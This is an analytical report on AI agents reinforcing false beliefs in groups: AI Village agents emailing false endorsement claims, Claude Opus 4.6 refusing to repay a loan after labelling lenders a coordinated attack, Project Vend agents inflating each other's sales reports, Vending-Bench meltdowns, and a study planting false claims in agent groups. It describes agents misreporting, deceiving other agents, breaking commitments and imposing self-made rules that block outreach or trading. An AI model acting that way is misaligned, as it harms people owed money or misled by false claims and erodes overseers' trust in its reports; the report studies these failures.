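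Other agents may find this distinction just as hard to make. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that clumsy mistakes could look like intentional sabotage in AI Village's 2026 sabotage game. The organisers have since begun to compare how often models deceive other agents. In August 2026, *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reported that DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate of duping other agents that the organisers had been able to detect so far.

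### What it cost and what stopped it

Over the two campaigns, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. AI Digest's two timelines add up to 180 to 220 emails, so they probably miss some. The timelines also describe the healthcare emails as a success, with 60 out of 60 delivered, but this means only that none bounced, and people may not have read them.

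No NGO is known to have acted on the Heifer claim, so the measurable harm was small, in large part because of the bad addresses. The agents' messages still credited a real charity with an endorsement it had refused to give, and the organisations they were sent to had no reason to doubt it. Visitors who could see the group's chat kept telling the agents that the contact list did not exist, but the recipients had no access to that chat, and few would have written back to check.

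Nobody corrected the belief while the agents were using it. The emails about Heifer probably stopped because the agents ran out of organisations to write to. According to the AI-written timeline, they had contacted every organisation on their tracking sheet by the end of 30 October, and they spent the goal's last day trying to fix a two-space error in a configuration file. AI Village mentions no correction sent to the recipients. The organisers stopped the agents from emailing strangers only in late December, after Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious.

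Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, argued that the organisers missed the point by dwelling on the agents' mistakes. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them email real people without human review. Binksmith replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty.

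In the Heifer case, a reviewer with access to the agents' inboxes could have caught the false claim before it left the group. A ban on unsolicited email keeps such claims away from strangers but leaves them in the agents' notes, where they can still shape what the group does. By the summer of 2026 some agents were applying stricter limits than the organisers had set. One of them, Luna, had filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone, although its goal at the time was outreach to other AI agents.

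## AI Village, 2026: requests to repay a loan are read as a coordinated attack

In August 2026, agents in the same Village as the Heifer case came to treat requests to repay a real loan as an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed money from a human and was due to pay it back. When several people asked it to do so, another agent, GLM-5.2, told the group that these people were running a coordinated pressure campaign. The next day a third agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found messages that it had sent and concluded that somebody had impersonated it. Opus 4.6 refused to repay.

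Most of this account comes from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, in which floomf2653 reconstructed the events from the Village's public replay, with times and links. It was a reply to a draft post in which three of the agents had told their own version. floomf2653 had been following the Village for several days and had no special access to it. The reconstruction once gives the date as 5 August, but the replay link beside that date opens on 6 August. AI Digest covers the events only in a few sentences of its agent profiles, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote and which may contain errors. The lender's side is known only from what the agents and floomf2653 quoted.

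### A loan and two invented tennis titles

According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), every agent in the Village had its own goal from 6 July to 6 November 2026. Opus 4.6 had to collect as much mana (Ṁ) as it could on Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on future events using mana, the site's own currency. Opus 4.5 had to win subscribers for its Substack newsletter, and GLM-5.2, a text-only model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to "maximize AI wellbeing in the world".

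AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* records that Opus 4.6 accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 from a Manifold user called Bayesian, with Opus 4.5 carrying the messages. The organisers had closed the group's chat to visitors a year earlier, but people could write to Opus 4.5 on Substack, where it was the only agent with a login, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

Opus 4.6 held bets on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, then realised it had hallucinated that he won two Grand Slam titles. At 11:51 on the morning of 6 August (all times are Pacific), it noted in its reasoning that the loan was due the next day and that its entire portfolio was illiquid, meaning it could not quickly turn its bets back into mana without losing some. It thought it should "seriously consider unwinding Sinner, even at a loss". floomf2653 takes this and other reasoning from around that time as evidence that Opus 4.6 meant to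 repay. That seems right, since Opus 4.6 was working out how to find the mana rather than whether it owed the debt.

### The afternoon of 6 August

At about 1:55 pm, Opus 4.5 told three Manifold users that Opus 4.6 was selling its Sinner bets and asked them to send money right away. Almost immediately, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and sent most of its mana away, and Opus 4.5 told the same three users to hold off. According to AI Digest, the loss was Ṁ1,765, and the intruder used an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, which was stored in a file that any user of the system could read. Opus 4.6 locked the file and reported the theft to the organisers.

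At about 2:24 pm, one of the three users, crthpl, asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 passed the request to the group's chat and to aydi, another of the three. Opus 4.6 replied that it would not send all its mana to anyone based on a relayed message, and that crthpl could email it directly. This was sensible, because a thief might well ask for everything in the account half an hour after a break-in. Opus 4.5 passed this reply to crthpl and the third user but not to aydi, so the last aydi had heard was the request to send everything to Bayesian.

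GLM-5.2 had started watching Opus 4.6's public Manifold page after the break-in. The page shows managrams, which are messages sent with a payment. At 3:12 pm crthpl used one to suggest that Opus 4.6 send its mana to Bayesian to "lock in that partial payback". Four minutes later GLM-5.2 posted a "security flag" in the chat. It said the managram repeated, by another route, a demand that Opus 4.6 had already refused. It filed the managram as instance 58 of "Pattern 14", with the description "channel-switching to re-attempt refused pressure". Pattern 14 was the agents' number for a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up money or access. But Opus 4.6 had told crthpl to stop going through Opus 4.5 and had asked for an email. The managram was not an email, but it was a direct message.

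At 3:24 pm, after reading more managrams, GLM-5.2 concluded that the repayment requests were "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". It cast crthpl as the intermediary, Bayesian as a creditor who used threatening language ("scam"), and another user as a source of social pressure. It told the group this and said that Opus 4.6 had already sent Ṁ100 as a good-faith partial payment and was "holding the line". It also asked the others to be careful about relaying anything more from crthpl.

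At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory notes from "IGNORE ALL SPAM" to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

This was a much wider instruction. An agent that ignores spam can still read a reasonable message about a debt. The new line ruled out messages by subject, so it treated a fair argument for repaying the same way as a threat. The line would also come back at the start of every session, as the line about the contact list had done in 2025. floomf2653 reports that later managrams offered Opus 4.6 ways to make a large profit by repaying, and that none had any effect.

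### The morning of 7 August

At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its Substack messages and found aydi offering to "backfill" the missing mana, pay the interest on the loan and send the money to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 considered this "VERY suspicious" and took it for another Pattern 14 attempt. Then it read its own messages to aydi from the day before. "I don't remember sending those specific messages", it thought, and it began to consider whether it had been hacked.

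aydi's offer was probably just a reply to Opus 4.5's own message. But the thread with aydi did not contain Opus 4.6's refusal, and by now the agents had settled on a story in which they were holding out against demands for mana. A message under Opus 4.5's name that passed on such a demand did not fit the story. Either its memory was incomplete or somebody else had written the message, and Opus 4.5 preferred the second explanation. It knew about the first kind of problem. Kozobarich quotes it as writing, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

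Opus 4.5 could have settled the matter in minutes by checking its threads with crthpl and the third user, which contained the refusal missing from aydi's thread, or by querying the previous day's transcript.

GLM-5.2 accepted the claim of impersonation, and the agents' draft post listed it as instance 66 of Pattern 14. GLM-5.2 could not confirm the claim, since it had no memory of Opus 4.5's messages either. floomf2653 attributes this to confirmation bias, because GLM-5.2's pattern predicted just such an impersonation. At 12:07 pm Opus 4.6 gave its final answer on the loan, saying that even if aydi sent it the full amount, passing on Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

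Opus 4.5 then told the story on Substack as one of an AI that had held firm under public pressure.

### What was real

The agents had good reason for some of their fears, and the table separates these from the rest.

| What the agents believed | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke into Opus 4.6's account | Somebody did, and the mana later came back | floomf2653 and AI Digest |
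| Somebody impersonated Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself | floomf2653; AI Digest calls the alarm a probable hallucination |
| Hostile people were pressing Opus 4.6 | Some messages were hostile, but many just asked it to repay | floomf2653 alone |
| A single campaign lay behind the messages | Various users wrote, most with a financial stake in repayment | floomf2653 alone |

According to floomf2653, the break-in later turned out to be "white hat" hacking, done to expose a weakness and not to profit from it, though floomf2653 does not explain who established this. The return of the mana fits that account.

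The campaign is the hardest of the four to judge, because GLM-5.2 was partly right. crthpl spoke up for Bayesian, and many people asked for the same thing within hours. floomf2653 concedes that some of the messages were clearly malicious and that the speed at which they all arrived would feel malicious too. But GLM-5.2 lacked evidence of bad faith. A lender who wants a loan back and people who support the lender will look coordinated even if they planned nothing. Some of them had apparently also bet on whether Opus 4.6 would pay, since floomf2653 describes a market that swung wildly as the agent's reasoning appeared in public.

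The lender's side also misjudged the situation. If GLM-5.2 quoted Bayesian correctly, Bayesian used the word "scam" on 6 August, a day before the loan was due, when Opus 4.6 was still trying to find the mana and had sent a first Ṁ100. The accusation was premature, and it gave GLM-5.2 its best evidence of a threat. Opus 4.6 did break its word a day later, and it is the only party known to have done so.

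AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5 treats the impersonation as a probable hallucination "from missing context", while its profile of Opus 4.6 still describes "a pressure campaign of impersonators". Opus 4.6 did check email headers to verify who was writing to it, so there may have been other impostors, but the profile names none. The same model wrote both summaries. As with the timeline that credited Heifer with reviewing the agents' tool, the organisers' published history still contains a version of the false belief after it was corrected.

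### What the label did to the gifts

Manifold charges Ṁ10 to send a managram. From the evening of 6 August into the next day, dozens of users paid the fee to tell Opus 4.6 that it should repay the loan. One sent Ṁ5,000, roughly the whole debt, and asked Opus 4.6 to use it to pay Bayesian.

At first the agents attributed these payments to the pressure campaign. The draft post instead said that community members had "spontaneously restored the balance" to over Ṁ5,800, and presented this as the community repairing the damage from the attack. floomf2653 attributes the change to the ambiguity of the payments, which were a friendly form of pressure and so could be read either way. Both readings left out what the senders had asked for. Once the agents had a story with an attacker and a victim, they could see a payment as part of the attack or part of the rescue, but not as coming from a third party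 who liked Opus 4.6 and thought it should pay its debts.

The label covered both a threat and a gift of the full amount owed, so it gave very little information about either. GLM-5.2 had counted 58 instances by the middle of the first afternoon, and the impersonation was number 66. Each new instance made the pattern look better established, and the agents kept no count of messages that didn't fit it.

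AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* describes the agent as a compulsive verifier that re-ran another agent's mathematical disproofs, caught a wrong number for a crisis hotline and often retracted its own errors. But it had trouble asking whether the larger project made sense. It later mass-produced numbered "patterns" as part of its wellbeing work, publishing 81,364 of them by 6 November, until it decided for itself that the first 200 had been worth more than the rest. GLM-5.2 had been asked to look after AIs, so it was reasonable for it to protect a colleague from harassment, but the job gave it much more reason to notice distress in Opus 4.6 than to notice that Bayesian was owed money.

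Something similar happened in the Village's sabotage game earlier in 2026. AI Village reports that technical problems had made GPT-5 rather quiet, which made the other agents wary of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur when it found its "egg" in GPT-5's code. In both cases the agents reached their conclusion before they had most of the evidence, and the later evidence was easy to read as support.

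### Whether the label caused the refusal

floomf2653 draws a direct line from the break-in to GLM-5.2's warning, to the new line in memory and to the refusal. AI Digest's profile suggests a simpler cause, which is that the loan was bound to clash with a goal of holding as much mana as possible. Opus 4.6's own explanation supports AI Digest. It mentioned its balance and its goal and said nothing of a campaign.

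But the goal can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 had the same goal on the morning of 6 August, when it was ready to sell its bets at a loss in order to repay. The goal is also a poor reason for turning down aydi's offer, since receiving Ṁ5,150 from aydi and passing it on would have left the balance unchanged. Even without aydi's money, Opus 4.6 could have paid the debt and kept about Ṁ650, if the draft post's figure of Ṁ5,800 is right.

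My reading of the sequence would be wrong if Opus 4.6 hadn't faced the cost of repaying until the deadline arrived. "Seriously consider" is not a decision, and plenty of borrowers mean to repay until the day comes. Probably both causes were needed. On 6 August the duty to repay conflicted with the goal, and once the agents had renamed that duty as coercion, they had no reason left to weigh against the goal. To be sure, one would have to rerun the afternoon without GLM-5.2's message.

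Another agent with the same goal, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided the problem by never borrowing. When a spectator joked about extending the loan idea to Sol, it answered that it did not accept loans, gifts, transfers or repayment commitments, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. But the strict rules Sol wrote for itself also left it making almost no trades for weeks. It conceded that they had become "goal-defeating paralysis" only after another agent passed on an outsider's criticism.

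The agents in the loan case also needed an outsider to correct them. floomf2653 began a reply by telling them that instance 66 had not happened as they described, and supported this with links to the minute. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.5 later learned its alarm was probably a hallucination, but doesn't say who told it. The correction covered the impersonation but seemingly not the debt. AI Digest reports the refusal and no later repayment. If Opus 4.6 sent only the Ṁ100, Bayesian lost Ṁ4,900 and the interest. According to floomf2653, people "got really upset about it".

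### Gemini 2.5 Pro, trapped and then besieged

floomf2653 thinks that GLM-5.2 should have treated Opus 4.5's alarm as a sign that Opus 4.5 needed help, as the Village had done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That agent had twice come to believe that something was working against it.

The first time was in the summer of 2025, when the agents were competing to sell merchandise. AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's own account, in which the "Publish" button on a printing service stopped responding, a drawing program opened whenever Gemini tried to continue, and its files, terminal and browser failed one after another. Tekofsky explains that Gemini was misclicking. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published a plea for help. Gemini recorded each error in its memory as a system fault, so it was inclined to read the next misclick as a fault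 too. Pattern 14 had a similar effect on the agents that used it.

The other agents were no help at this stage. Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. The organisers repaired Gemini's machine and talked to Gemini until it seemed better. This was unusual, since AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026) notes that the staff generally wait for agents to ask for help. Agents continued to blame their computers for problems. In December 2025, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), they wrote elaborate reports of supposed bugs until an organiser told them that most were user error. It is unclear whether they picked up this habit from Gemini or developed it separately.

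The second time, in June 2026, Gemini had gone from blaming faults to blaming an enemy. It wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", and by then it took even successes as evidence of the adversary. When a web search worked, Gemini concluded that the search had got past the adversary's filter, which must therefore work by keywords.

This time the organisers asked the other agents to help, telling them to "remain true to what you think is logical and real" (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026). Fifteen models joined the chat. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. Others strongly advised Gemini not to dismantle its firewall, which it was about to do. Opus 4.6 pointed out that any firewall shows blocked connections like the ones on Gemini's screen. Gemini then fetched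 a web page with a command-line tool and did a dry run of a software installation. Both tests worked, and it announced that it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary.

AI Village reports that the recovery took nine minutes. In AI Digest's timeline, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, the decisive tests come about an hour after the organisers' message, so the two probably measure from different starting points. Either way, the recovery was quick, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

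The loan episode came only six weeks after Gemini's. Opus 4.6 had been sceptical in June, but in August it was among the agents who believed they were under attack. GLM-5.2 had not seen the June episode, because it joined the Village on 3 July, eleven days later. In June an organiser had told the other agents that a colleague was struggling and that they should stick to what they thought was real. In August they heard of an attack from the agent responsible for their wellbeing, on a day when there had been a genuine break-in, and nobody asked them to doubt it. Gemini's theory was also easier to test, because a command can show whether a network is blocked but not whether a stranger on Manifold means well. However, the agents could have checked the claim that somebody had impersonated Opus 4.5 as easily as Gemini's blockade, so difficulty of testing does not excuse that belief.

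Gemini recovered only partly. It accepted the organisers' goals again, but AI Village found it no better at achieving them than before. It stopped blaming its misclicks on an adversary and blamed them on bugs instead.

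## Project Vend, 2025: a shopkeeper agent and its manager inflate each other's reports

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents manage businesses, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. After the companies gave the shopkeeper a second agent as its manager, the two agents sometimes wrote to each other all night. After one such night they were celebrating an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Unlike the borrower in the loan case, they were under no pressure from anyone.

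### Two agents on one model

The shopkeeper, Claudius, set prices, looked for suppliers and took requests from employees over Slack. In the first phase it worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things at a loss. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in phase two Claudius switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also got better tools and a manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel for agents.

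Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space interview with Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, Petersson says they prompted Cash "super hard" to put profit first because Claudius tended to say yes to customers.

In one message, Cash praised Claudius for taking in $408.75, set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and ended with "Build the empire". Cash put the revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which add up to $63.55 less than the target. The error was small, but the manager's figures evidently needed checking too.

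### Infinite pipeline

Anthropic published two messages from the night of the "infinite pipeline". In the first, under a heading about eternal transcendence, Cash announced that the business had gone from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. In sales, a pipeline is the set of deals a business hopes to close. Claudius replied "PERFECT!" and called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. It ticked off three phrases it attributed to Cash, repeated the figures as "ultimate completion metrics", and counted 27 notes that documented the journey.

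The $527 may have been real, but the four continents are harder to explain, because the shop's only locations were in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic mentions no deals anywhere else. Claudius's ticks show only that Cash had made the claims. But an agent that later opened one of the 27 notes could easily have taken ticks in a list of metrics to mean that someone had checked the claims.

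The second of these two messages repeats the same numbers with more praise. Petersson says in Latent Space that as the agents kept writing to each other, their messages filled with capital letters and became more existential and religious. When Andon's team grouped the agents' messages by similarity, a language model labelled one cluster with words such as "religious" and "transcendence".

It is doubtful that the agents believed in the pipeline, in this report's sense, because no source mentions an order or a price that depended on it. The exchange is known to have used a night of computing. The claim clearly became more extreme, but no more consequential action followed.

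Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) includes a shorter exchange that bears more directly on business decisions. The report anonymises its examples, but the deployment is probably Project Vend, since both have a manager over two other agents and both managers talk of an "empire". After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and wrote that the idea "could generate $500+ monthly recurring with zero risk". The manager replied, "$500+ monthly recurring with zero risk = EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

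The manager dropped the word "could" in a single reply, while the operations agent still had to find out the price of a pass. The manager also treated the two-hour deadline as proof of "systematic excellence", although the operations agent had only just promised to meet it. Andon Labs presents this as a mild case.

### The payment crisis

The most extreme example in the same report began when customers were asking for refunds and Andon's staff, who processed them by hand, had not responded for some time. At 7:09 pm the manager agent noted in its reasoning that more than 30 minutes had passed, and marked the lack of response "VERIFIED permanent". It then declared that nobody could restore payments and that the "empire foundation" was destroyed, using the word "nuclear" throughout.

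The agent had good evidence that a task was waiting for a person but none that the person would never come, so it wrote "VERIFIED" based only on the wait. Andon Labs says there were many similar passages from the episode, during which the agent also created a pile of practically meaningless notes and tasks. If the agent was Cash, it may have caused some of the backlog itself, because Anthropic reports that Cash tripled the number of refunds.

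This was the manager's private reasoning, and Andon mentions no other agent that accepted the alarm, so the crisis is poor evidence that agents escalate each other's confusion. Andon attributes the growth of such language to models interacting "with themselves and other models". It adds that grandiosity is "often largest in agent-to-agent communication", where messages are consistently wordier and less professional than those to customers. This comparison doesn't show whether an agent gets more carried away with another agent than in its own reasoning, and the most extreme passage Andon prints comes from private reasoning.

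Andon reports that in extreme cases the sense of urgency stops agents from using their tools efficiently. It worries that an agent prone to escalation could cause a catastrophic misunderstanding in another setting. However, it had not seen any model take power-seeking actions despite the talk of empire, and no operations agent had tried to overrule the manager over months of work.

### Why the manager was a weak check

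After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic counts both as entirely lost revenue. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

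Claudius seems to have shifted its leniency from discounts to refunds, as discounts fell while refunds rose. This may be because Cash had told Claudius never to price anything below a 50% margin, and a refund doesn't break that rule. Anthropic does not offer this explanation.

Cash probably did not cause the whole fall in discounts either. Anthropic says that better prompts helped too, and that employees had begun to tire of haggling. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results and dates steady profits from October. Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The rule made Claudius consult a source outside the conversation, whereas Cash was another copy of its own model.

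In Latent Space, Backlund says that Cash, the manager, started out strict but gave way. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would allow an exception, and after enough back and forth the two held the same view. Cash presumably learned of customers' troubles mainly from Claudius, so most of the requests it saw were ones that customers had already persuaded another copy of the same model to support.

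Suppose a hard-luck story persuades each agent three times in ten. If the manager judges independently of the shopkeeper, a story persuades both about 9 times in 100. If the manager reacts exactly as the shopkeeper does, it persuades both 30 times in 100, as often as if there were no manager. Cash did somewhat better than that, since it refused about one request in nine, and some of the requests it approved may have deserved a yes. But a second opinion from the same model adds much less protection than an independent one.

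The clearest example began when an employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash, the manager, called the idea "Brilliant!" and worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, with the shop and the customer paying each other the difference if the market price moved. It thought the arrangement could work for other goods too. Cash had added detail and enthusiasm to the mistake, and neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

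Claudius was also careless with numbers. During the vote on the manager's name, one participant told it that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had pledged the votes of every Apple employee, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to the count. A manager with the same weakness is unlikely to question a total that Claudius reports.

People kept the agents on track better than Cash, the manager agent, did. Andon Labs found that agents returned to their goals when staff or well-meaning customers reminded them of profitability and asked whether a plan was feasible, which was more or less Cash's job. One likely reason people did better is that they were not inclined to agree with whatever the agent said next.

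Anthropic also added a third agent, Clothius, to design and order custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit. According to The Decoder, stress balls earned a margin of over 40%, though hats with the shop's logo lost about 50%. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation of roles, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius had its own work and tools, so it did not need to approve Claudius's decisions, and neither agent took on the other's bad decisions.

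This doesn't prove that dividing the work is better than supervision. Branded merchandise may be easier to sell at a profit to people who like the brand, and it became easier to profit from some of the tungsten cubes after Andon bought a laser engraver.

### Alone with a $2 fee

Andon had already seen an agent's confusion escalate without a colleague. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and tells a sub-agent, also run by a language model, to refill the machine. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with the most money on average, about $2,218 compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its shortest run went very badly.

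On the morning of an order's expected delivery date, the agent assumed it had already arrived, though it could still come later that day. The sub-agent found nothing to put in the machine. The agent also believed the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the rule concerned ten days of unpaid fees. It emailed an executive team that did not exist, then announced it was closing the business.

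The simulation had no way to close a business, so the fee continued, and the agent concluded that somebody was stealing from it. It wrote to the FBI's internet crime centre to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It got no reply because the developers had not programmed one. Whenever the agent failed to use a tool, it received an automatic reminder to continue its mission. It first answered that the business was dead and only crimes were occurring. Then it wrote an imitation of a federal crime database entry that listed these reminders as possible offences. Later it said that the laws of physics made the business impossible, and after that it replied with descriptions of its own silence in brackets.

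It wrongly called the daily fee a theft, but its figures were correct. It reported $24 as stolen, which was twelve daily fees, and $476 as under attack, which was the rest of the original $500.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure was closer to the manager's payment crisis. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and wrongly decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. Haiku emailed the supplier every day, and its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50, and it later instructed its sub-agent to prepare a "total nuclear legal intervention". The FBI case is a cleaner comparison because Haiku was not entirely alone. Another language model wrote the supplier's replies, which Haiku dismissed as evasive.

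### What the pair and the lone agent have in common

In both settings, very little new information came from outside. Petersson hypothesizes in Latent Space that after hours of talk, Cash and Claudius's context windows filled with their own messages, and the pair drifted back towards behaving like the helpful assistants they were trained to be, despite their prompts. The lone agent's context window filled in a similar way. The automatic reminder added nothing about fees, deliveries or the FBI, so the most recent account of events was always the agent's own.

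Neither conversation had a natural end, either. A person who believes the business has closed or the mission is complete can stop, but an agent running in a loop has to write something at the next step. Both the pair and the lone agent wrote a stronger version of what they had already written. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Petersson suggests that the repeated reminder may be one reason for such failures.

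How full the context window is seems to matter less. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day an agent's memory filled up and the average day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. In the later interview, Backlund nonetheless recalled very full context windows as almost the main lesson of the benchmark. The published figures do not support that recollection, although they track sales and do not directly measure the language an agent uses.

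The biggest difference is that Claudius endorsed what Cash wrote, while the reminder contradicted the lone agent's belief that it had no mission left. The lone agent still became more extreme, so escalation did not require a partner's agreement. The pair sounded triumphant and the lone agent despairing, probably because the pair had some sales to celebrate and the lone agent had none.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation for both settings. It argues that a slight bias, almost invisible in a single answer, grows out of control when a model keeps building on its own output, and it treats a conversation between two instances of Claude as such a case. In its own tests, Anthropic had seen such conversations drift towards spiritual themes. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interviewee who spent a night reading the transcripts calls the pattern startlingly consistent.

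Different models can also escalate together. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from another developer. The two started on the nature of consciousness and "just… keep escalating in the same direction". A manager model from another developer might have caught more of Claudius's mistakes, but this example suggests that it would not necessarily have stopped the escalation.

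Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations with more forceful prompts. Some lone agents recovered without help. In Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business, but then noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius insisted for about 36 hours that it was human. It claimed to have signed Andon's contract in person, at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it then invented a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had tampered with it for April Fools' Day. This second false belief ended the first, and Claudius apologised to its customers and went back to normal.

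### Newer models

By the time of the Latent Space interview, Cash and Claudius were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work. Cash took on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled everyday requests and was better at avoiding prices that were too low. Backlund thought the strict manager was needed less. The division of work was similar to the separation of roles that Anthropic had credited for Clothius's results.

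The two agents still misread each other. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would do it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the order had gone through, so its cheerful report of the purchase appeared right below Cash's instruction. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed and that they would have to talk about its job. The accusation was wrong, at least this time, because Claudius had not seen the instruction before it placed the order.

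The meltdowns also seem to have become milder. Petersson recalls a robot vacuum cleaner controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could not dock with a faulty charger. As its battery ran down, it wrote pages about an existential crisis, including a musical about itself. Later models the team tried showed some of this behavior, but to a lesser extent. He is more worried by faults that get worse from one model to the next, such as the lying he reports in recent Claude models competing in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market.

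A calmer agent can still be wrong about its business. An agent that runs a shop for Andon in San Francisco lost track of its scheduling tool and began to manage staff hours in its own text files. It closed the shop at weekends and said this gave the team a break, but the scheduling tool still had people down to work.

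## Experiments that plant a false claim in a group of agents

The four episodes can't show how much a colleague adds to a false belief. Claudius and its manager worked each other up, but the lone agent in Vending-Bench wrote to the FBI with no colleague to encourage it, and nobody can rerun the AI Village without o3. Experimenters can test a colleague's effect by asking an agent a question alone, then planting a false claim among its colleagues and checking whether it abandons a correct answer.

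### Five colleagues who argue for the wrong answer

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. He lived until 2013. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, looked for something similar in 13 language models, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as general knowledge, common misconceptions and sport. For each question, a model had picked the most tempting wrong option. Each model being tested first answered alone, and then the other members of the group argued for that wrong option.

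Only one agent in each group was a test subject. A model instructed to mislead wrote the lines for the others. In the simpler version, these other agents had no roles, and each gave two or three sentences of plausible but faulty reasoning. In the other version, five speakers had different roles. The first stated the wrong answer with confidence, and the second added invented details. The third agreed, which made the view look like the majority's, and the fourth endorsed it as an expert. The fifth began with a doubt and let the others persuade it.

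One question asked how many tails humans have. The test subject answered "none" when alone, and again after five speakers without roles hinted that the embryo has three vestigial tails. When the five speakers with roles made much the same argument, it answered "three".

To measure such changes, Xu and colleagues calculated a "reality shift rate" for each model:

shift rate = (questions it got right alone but wrong after the discussion) ÷ (questions it got right alone)

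The table gives the plain error rates for six of the models, as percentages of all questions. In the last column, the agent answered in a new session, using only its own notes on the discussion without roles.

| Model | Alone | Right after a group without roles | Right after a group with roles | Later, from notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 28.7 | 45.9 | 24.1 |
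| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.2 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.6 | 70.3 | 99.7 | 88.0 |

All 13 models made more mistakes right after a discussion than alone. Knowing the subject well gave them little protection. On general knowledge, the models got only 9.4% of questions wrong alone, yet they abandoned 48.1% of their right answers after discussion in a group without roles. The rates for history and events are harder to interpret because the models got half of those questions wrong alone, so some of the right answers they abandoned must have been lucky guesses.

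The group with roles had a higher shift rate than the group without them for nine of the 13 models. The paper's text mentions DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only exception, but its figures show three more, Llama 3.3-70B and two of the Qwen3 models. Roles raised Claude 4 Sonnet's shift rate from 15.5% to 35.2% but made almost no difference for most of the Qwen3 models.

Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the group and found that the first misleading speaker had the largest effect. When speakers had no assigned roles, one misleading speaker overturned about 37% of right answers and seven overturned about 56%, with no further increase in larger groups. This fits the contact list in the Village, where the other agents accepted o3's claim about it before anyone else had confirmed it.

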